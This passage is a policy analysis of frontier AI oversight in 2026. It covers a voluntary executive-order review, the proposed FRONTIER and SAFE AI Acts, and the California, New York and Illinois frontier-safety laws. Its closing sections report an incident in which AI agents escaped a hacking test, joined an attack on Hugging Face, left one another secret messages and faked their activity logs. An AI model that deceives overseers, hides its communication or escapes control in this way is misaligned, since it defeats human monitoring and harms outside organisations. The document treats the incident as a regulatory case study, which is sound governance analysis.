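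The public may also take the end of a waiting period as approval. Merger law deals with this by letting the agencies sue after the waiting period ends. The Federal Trade Commission allowed Facebook to buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, then sued in 2020 to undo both purchases, although a judge ruled against the agency in 2025. An AI law could also let the government act later and forbid developers to advertise that the government had cleared a model, though some customers would probably still assume that it had.

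Foreign developers pose a problem that better drafting can't solve. A country can require notice from companies that sell there, but it has little power over a developer abroad that posts a model's weights online for anyone to download. If only domestic developers have to wait, some of their customers may switch to foreign models. Efficiency gains make the problem worse, because each year more organizations can afford to build a model with a given dangerous ability.

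Notice from domestic developers would still help a government prepare for foreign models. Suppose an American company reports that its new model can break into a common kind of hospital network, and a foreign developer releases an open-weight model with the same ability six months later. The government can't stop the second release, but hospitals would have had six months to repair their networks.

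## United States federal government: voluntary review and proposed law

No federal law requires a developer to tell the United States government about a frontier model before releasing it. The government relies on a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, on developers' testing agreements with CAISI, and on powers Congress granted for other purposes, such as export controls. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would go further, but none had passed by early December 2026.

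### What the executive order provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

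The order gives the "determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult other officials. The order's sentence on this immediately follows one about the threshold, so it could mean that the director sets the threshold, decides which models exceed it, or both.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets a developer:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered;
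- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though many reports described them as a period before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, correctly describes the order as asking for previews of models before the public gets them, but leaves out the partners. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on March 1 and to the public on April 1, the government's 30 days could begin on January 30, which is 61 days before the public release. If the developer has no partner stage, the order gives no date to count back from.

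Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers the government two days of access, or none, is still within the order's terms.

The last clause of Section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The clause limits only that section, so officials keep their powers under other laws. Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

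The order also gives developers no enforceable rights. It directs officials to protect developers' secrets, but a company whose test results leaked could sue only under a separate contract or statute.

### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft had a longer period. The Machine Herald (2026), a news site that uses AI to write its articles, reported in May that developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. It called the arrangement voluntary, but Tech Jack Solutions calls it mandatory. Tech Jack Solutions also says that OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly pushed for 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly lobbied the president before the White House withdrew the draft. The White House has not confirmed either claim, and neither site is a strong source.

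Thirty days looks like a compromise between 90 and 14, but neither account identifies who proposed it. The cut from 90 days to 30 was smaller than it looks because the two periods end at different events. In the example above, a 90-day period before public release would have started on January 1, only 29 days earlier than the period under the final order.

The final order is close to what some officials wanted in the spring. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on May 5 that they favored giving the government first access to new models but no power to block them.

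### The unpublished framework

On August 3 the White House announced that it had met its deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day but had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

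Most of what the public knows comes from Axios's interviews with unnamed people briefed on that meeting, published in *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). By their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration take part.

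The framework leaves out open-weight models, which is strange because nobody can recall them after release, so a review beforehand is the last chance to catch a problem. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding such models.

Officials also encouraged companies to send models as close as possible to public release. This makes the tests more relevant, because the government examines nearly the same version that customers will get. But a review at that stage would come too late to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face.

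Axios's *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (September 2026) reported that company participants could not scan or photograph the final framework document and were essentially relying on memory. The document had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported a further concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the terms.

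The NSA has good reason to keep its benchmark questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn which skills the government considers dangerous. The government could still publish its procedure, including the definition of a covered model, the deadlines and the method for choosing partners, without revealing the questions.

Critics with different politics have objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it was a "de facto licensing regime." Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies can't protect the public, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Thierer's description overstates the legal position, since a company may refuse the review. But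 the White House had pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in the same month that Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, so a company might reasonably fear consequences for refusing.

It is unclear from public accounts whether any model has gone through the framework's review. GPT-6 Astra is the most likely early case. OpenAI told the administration in August that it would delay the model, and it gave the US government and other partners access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. But a company could do both without using the framework. The government could settle the question by publishing a list of reviewed models and review dates, which would reveal nothing about its benchmarks.

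### CAISI, the NSA and outside assessors

The Commerce Department's testing agreements are separate from the order. CAISI's predecessor made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 the department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service points out that the 2024 agreements did not require the government to tell the public about the testing.

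The executive order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department a consulting role through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but the NSA director makes the determination. CAISI, the civilian body with the testing agreements, therefore has less formal power under the order than the NSA, an intelligence agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Fortune that AI governance belongs in a civilian body.

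The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, much of it classified, so it is a sensible choice to write the benchmarks. But on the broader reading of the order, the official who sets the benchmarks also decides which models meet them. If a benchmark missed an important kind of attack, the NSA would wrongly clear a model. Three days after the order, the president issued a national security memorandum telling agencies to work with industry to give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models. The NSA may therefore be reviewing models that it also wants to use.

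The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centers to act as assessors, partly for this reason. Their staff could run the classified benchmarks separately and record any disagreement with the NSA. Under the current order they could only advise, because the NSA director makes the determination. The president would have to amend the order to give them a binding role. Axios' sources described a review by several agencies, which might also catch some mistakes, but only if the other agencies have staff who know enough about hacking to challenge the NSA.

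The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. Agencies also have to carry out the order with existing funds. Federal systems would hold sensitive details about many models, which would give attackers a new target.

### Three tiers of developer in the FRONTIER Act

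The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace some of this voluntary system with legal duties. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft in June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan led the three Republicans and three Democrats who sponsored the bill in July. The House referred it to its Energy and Commerce and science committees on July 23.

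The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives has three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A company that has started training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
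| Large | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government; report on the risks of internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a government-licensed verifier for ongoing assessment |

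The bill would not generally require developers to notify the government before releasing a model. A developer could publish its report when it released the model, so the government would learn about the model at the same time as the public. If a developer released a model confidentially to partners, it could delay publication but would have to send the report to the government by the time the partners got the model. Officials might also hear of an unreleased model through the reports on internal use or through a verifier.

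The public would also learn little about incidents. Reports would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would give Congress anonymized totals once a year, starting by January 2028. "Loss of control" of a model counts as an incident, but the bill doesn't define the term. A developer could therefore argue that a model was still under control if it attacked an outside company while following its test instructions.

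### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The bill separates auditing from verification. The annual auditor would check whether a large developer had followed its own safety framework, while the verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices were good enough. If a framework allowed staff to release a model after one afternoon of testing, an auditor could find full compliance, but a verifier should still object. The 737 MAX shows the value of verification, since Boeing and its regulator could both suggest that a dangerous plane had followed the rules.

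Developers would choose and hire their own auditors and verifiers. The bill bans financial interests between a developer and its auditor, and any fee that depends on the audit's result. A verifier would have to show the government that it was independent of the AI industry and report its funding sources. But a developer could still choose a lenient verifier, a weakness that Gujarat removed by assigning auditors at random.

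Several of the bill's provisions would discourage verifiers from being lenient. Verifiers would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so a developer could not see a report first and ask for it to be softened. If new information overturned an earlier favorable finding, the verifier would have seven days to report it. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat. These assessments would be optional, and the bill does not require a different verifier to carry them out.

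The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a reason to warn developers about problems. However, a cautious verifier might list every conceivable problem to protect its license, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

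Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue a verifier. Licensed verifiers would have immunity except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The immunity should attract more firms to a market with few qualified staff, but it also removes one of the ordinary penalties for careless work. Oversight by the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, would therefore matter more.

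Under the standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both how likely and how large each is. This is better than the developer's own calculation in one respect, because it includes harm to other people. But the standard is flawed because it compares releasing the model with having no model at all, when the choice is often between releasing now and releasing later.

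In the earlier hypothetical, a model had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. Two more months of work would have reduced the expected loss by $400 million at a total cost of $300 million. If the model's benefits were worth $2 billion, it would pass the bill's test immediately, even though society as a whole would be better off waiting. The Under Secretary could reduce this problem by including in the minimum requirements for assessments that verifiers consider whether a modest delay would remove much of the risk.

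### Emergency orders

If a verifier decides that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack, and a model evading human control.

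The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and would not have to wait for a referral. The procedure has two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too immediate. The order lapses after 45 days at most.
2. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

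The government also faces tight deadlines. A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

Courts could block a provisional order while it was in effect only on constitutional grounds. A federal court in Washington could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, a test that usually favors the agency. The procedure is therefore closer to a clinical hold on a drug trial than to merger law. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

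An emergency order could also be more precise than June's export controls, which led Anthropic to switch off its models for everyone. Under the bill, the Secretary could restrict only certain users or uses, or lift the restriction once the developer added a specific safeguard. The order would have to state the conditions for ending it.

In return, the bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by giving a different reason, such as a national security risk short of catastrophe. Anthropic described the weakness behind the June ban as narrow, so a dispute over the same facts might well depend on which reason the government gave.

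### Thresholds that only go up

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the bill would not count them as frontier models. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending at least every two years and choose the levels best suited to covering dangerous models and developers, but could only raise them. The official therefore could not lower the computing threshold to cover a dangerous model that took only 10^25 operations to train.

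The emergency power has the same limit. The Secretary generally could not use it against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous, though an order against a larger model would also cover later models trained largely on its outputs. The exclusivity clause also applies only to frontier models, so officials could still use export controls on the smaller model, but they would be improvising rather than following the careful procedure set for large training runs.

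### State law

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the frontier-safety statutes of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

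The July bill's override is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date, while the June version would have ended after three years. Capitol Releases reports that the sponsors reworked the bill over seven weeks of feedback, narrowing the override, and that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, then endorsed the bill.

The override would also take effect on enactment, before some of the federal duties meant to replace the state laws. Large developers would have a year to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit. During that year, a state might be unable to enforce its own framework rule, and the federal one would not yet apply. The word "new" adds to the uncertainty, because a state could argue that a statute already in force imposes no new obligation. Delaying the override until the federal duties began would prevent this gap.

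State attorneys general would keep a role. Besides receiving confidential reports, those who opted in could sue developers for up to $1 million a day per violation.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the override and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, but an engineer could not use that route to report that managers had skipped required tests. The bill also does not protect the engineer from being fired.

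On November 19, Trahan released a summary of "her updated" FRONTIER Act and promised to release the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service. That wording doesn't make clear whether Obernolte supports the changes.

### Rival proposals

Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It differs most clearly from the July bill on the role of the states. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the federal rules "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Developers might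 then face several sets of rules, but a state could respond to a danger that Congress had overlooked.

On October 16, Politico published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The draft would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) adds that the government would have to prove such a risk in court before blocking a model, and that evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

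*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The comparison with today is fair, since the June export controls took effect without a judge's approval. But part of this criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which also requires an imminent catastrophe and would close off other federal routes to stopping a release on that ground. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model stays available until a judge agrees. If a model could spread an attack within hours, that delay could matter more than any other difference between the two bills.

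Requiring a court's approval for a pause protects developers from officials who want to punish a company, and Anthropic has recent reason to want that protection. A compromise would let the Secretary impose a pause of a few days without a court's approval but require it for anything longer.

| | Who evaluates | Who can block a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Government officials, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the order | No override |
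| FRONTIER Act, July text | Auditors and licensed verifiers, hired by the developer | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review afterward | Overrides state rules on transparency, auditing and incidents |
| SAFE AI Act, as announced | An outside reviewer, with no method of appointment announced | The government, in an emergency | States may go further |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators without a license | A court, at the government's request | Overrides some state laws |

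Other members of Congress would give more power to other departments. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July after the Hugging Face attack. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

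In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test the most powerful models before developers could sell them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that every developer above a compute threshold would have to take part. Of these proposals, only theirs clearly requires a government test before every covered release. The requirement would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but a shortage of government testers could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones.

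### After the midterm elections

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still writing it when voters elected a new Congress on November 3. It became a full discussion draft on December 2, according to the Targeted News Service. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The executive order remains in force, but a president can revoke it, as President Trump revoked President Biden's.

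Even if the next Congress acted quickly, an independent assessment would take a long time to arrive. If Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by December 28. If the government licensed a verifier with room for new clients that day, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until mid-2029.

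## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier developers while Congress debates its own. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's main duties start a year later. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says all three laws share a core requirement that developers publish information about their safety work and report serious incidents. None of the laws requires developers to notify the state before releasing a model, or lets officials block a release because the model is dangerous.

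### The shared template

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely follows the definitions in the other two laws. As under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Developers are only "encouraged" to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

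A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses the approach, so it could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by explaining when it uses them, without promising to use them for any particular model.

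The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. This requirement would make a change like Anthropic's rollback of its pause commitment easier to notice, but would not prevent it. A developer could loosen a rule on May 1, release a model on May 2 that the old rule would have held back, and publish the new rule on May 31.

A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The report must cover the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card that contains this information is enough. Giving the model to selected partners to use counts as deployment, but giving it to outsiders such as Apollo Research mainly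 for research or evaluation does not.

The template would have forbidden the late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 if those models were above the computing threshold. But a developer can meet the deadline by publishing at the moment of release, which leaves officials no time to act beforehand. Developers may also redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, though they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

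Incident reports cover only four kinds of event, which Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, find that all three laws define identically:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
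- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three items require actual harm. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was hurt.

The deadline also depends on when the developer discovers the incident. If a reportable incident happened on March 1 and the company discovered it on May 1, California's law would require a report by May 16 and New York's by about May 4. That 12-day difference matters much less than the two-month delay in discovery, and none of the deadlines helps if a company isn't looking for incidents.

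California and Illinois give narrow protection to employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Illinois's law covers an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a data center engineer who happens to see someone switch off a monitor may not. Illinois's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to California's law had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

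| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident report due | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
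| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In Illinois, only the state attorney general can seek the penalties, and only from large developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could train a model above the threshold and face no fine under the act for failing to report on it. The fines are also small for the companies they cover. In the earlier hypothetical, waiting two months cost the developer $200 million, so a $1 million fine for breaking a promise to wait would be 0.5% of what the developer saved by not waiting. But a state could allege many violations at once, and a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

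### California's reports on internal use

SB 53 is a smaller version of SB 1047, a bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said SB 53 takes a "very light-touch approach" centered on transparency.

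SB 53 comes closest to requiring advance notice in its rules on internal use. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule specified by the large frontier developer", according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, Cal OES's page for the state's reporting portal. The state could in principle learn of a dangerous model months before the public does.

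In practice it might not, because employees could use a new model for weeks before the next summary was due, as they could under the FRONTIER Act's similar schedule. The duty also covers only the assessments a company makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that this rewards developers for skipping assessments or doing them badly unless the law sets minimum requirements. A large developer's framework must address internal use, which limits how much the developer can skip, but the developer writes the framework.

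Brookings gives the deadline for reporting critical incidents as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Fifteen days gives a company time to investigate before reporting, but an official who hears of an attack two weeks later can do little to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies send a simple notice immediately and a full account after they have dealt with the problem.

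### What New York's negotiators removed

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025 than the one that will take effect. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, the June bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model if the developer itself determined that the model would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This was the only ban on release in any of the three states' frontier laws. Because it relied on the developer's own assessment, a developer that honestly underestimated the risk could have released the model legally.

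Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced much of the act with language modeled on California's law, which contains no ban on release. A requirement for outside audits in an earlier version of the bill was also removed during the negotiations.

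New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a fifth of the time California allows. It also gained a dedicated office, which The Machine Herald says is in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The department is used to supervising companies that know more about their own risks than it does. The new office will need staff who can understand capability evaluations, and such people are scarce. Its usefulness will depend on whether it asks follow-up questions or mainly files what developers send.

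### Illinois's required audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year, starting January 1, 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls this requirement a first, with "no analog in California or New York law".

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

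The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not expressly mention access to the models. An auditor could argue that it needs model access to check a particular claim, and the developer could reply that its test records are enough.

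The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. These requirements would make a careless audit easier to recognize.

However, the report goes first to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send that copy to the state. If officials ask for more, the act gives them access to the report "with redactions". It does not expressly give them a right to the full version. If an auditor found that a company had skipped a required test of its defenses against theft, and the company redacted the finding as a cybersecurity secret, officials would see the redaction and the company's explanation for it instead of the finding.

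The attorney general might still obtain the full report in an investigation. The act requires developers to keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward. It also exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, which suggests its drafters expected officials to hold some. But an official needs a reason to investigate, and that reason may be in the redacted passage. A short amendment letting officials read the full report at the developer's offices would fix this with little added risk of a leak.

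Illinois also has a registration rule that resembles a license. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, offices, major owners and contacts, but nothing about what its models can do. Registered developers share the state's cost of administering the act, which amounts to a small industry levy, but the levy does not pay for auditors.

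Some of what Illinois collects may not reach the people who could use it. Officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries on internal use. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing because the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security, and a state emergency agency is poorly placed to act on that information.

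### Following a framework and having a good one

The Illinois auditor, like the annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act, checks whether a company follows its own framework but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about biological weapons and to add safeguards if the model answers at least 45 correctly. If a model gets 44, the auditor can confirm that staff asked all 50 questions, graded the answers correctly and applied the rule, so the company has complied. Someone judging the framework itself would want to know how human experts score on the same questions, whether 50 questions are enough, and why a model that gets 44 is safe without safeguards, but the company could pass its audit every year without answering any of this.

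The act requires a company's framework to describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. An auditor can therefore check that the review took place, but has no duty to say whether its conclusion was right.

There is a reasonable case for starting with compliance. An auditor can check from records whether a company ran the tests it promised, but experts still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe. A private auditor who could reject a framework would in effect be writing safety policy without a settled standard. Compliance audits would also have caught some real faults, such as a missed review or an unmonitored system, if the framework had promised the review or the monitoring.

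That proviso creates a bad incentive. If the law punishes only broken promises, lawyers will advise companies to make vague ones. A company that promises 20 business days of outside testing breaks its framework if the evaluator gets 19, but one that promises "appropriate" outside testing can hardly break its framework. Minimum requirements for what frameworks contain would counter this incentive, as would a separate judgment of whether frameworks are adequate, like the one licensed verifiers would make under the federal FRONTIER Act.

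### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three laws with a track record so far, and little of that record is public. The largest developers published safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to, according to Cal OES's page, so their continued publication is weak evidence that the law works. The law's main addition is that a company can now be fined for not following the framework it published.

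Cal OES has set up the portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, but its page doesn't show how many of either it has received. The law provides for yearly reports to the legislature, starting in 2027, with anonymized information about incidents. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, seven months after the law took effect, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported.

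The hearing was about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. A Cal OES official testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, could have applied. Arnold and Llerena went through its conditions in July:

| Condition | Did the attack meet it? |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls | Arguably; public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did |
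| It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior | Arguably; the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack |
| The incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Hardest to show, since there was no injury and little financial damage |

The evidence on the first condition became stronger in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation of the incident. According to Mission Local's summary, agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a fairly clear case of deceiving whoever reads them. Cal OES had given its view about two weeks before the investigation came out. Under the present rule, a developer has to know how serious an incident was before it must report anything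 to the state, and this timing is a good argument for requiring a report while the facts are still uncertain.

Even a mandatory report would have contained little, because Illinois's act requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, and "a short and plain statement". Arnold and Llerena say officials would need to know, for example, how strong the test environment was, how the company detected the breach, and whether it had seen warning signs. They want states to have the power to investigate and to adjust the rules.

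The voluntary investigation by METR and Redwood produced the best public account of the incident, but it also had gaps because OpenAI set its scope. OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded.

Cal OES's position has some merit. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Anthropic's search of its own transcripts flagged millions of them but found only four serious incidents, so a very broad rule could overwhelm a small office with false alarms. A rule covering any unauthorized access to another organization's systems would have applied to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic but not to millions of harmless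 transcripts.

### Alleged breaches and the lawsuit against OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when critics alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, though the site is anonymous and a weak source. Calvin complained that OpenAI seemed to be "saying that the criteria was ambiguous" instead of admitting a breach. That may be a good defense if a framework really is ambiguous, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises.

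California's main legal action came later and relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about how closely it supervised such tests. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

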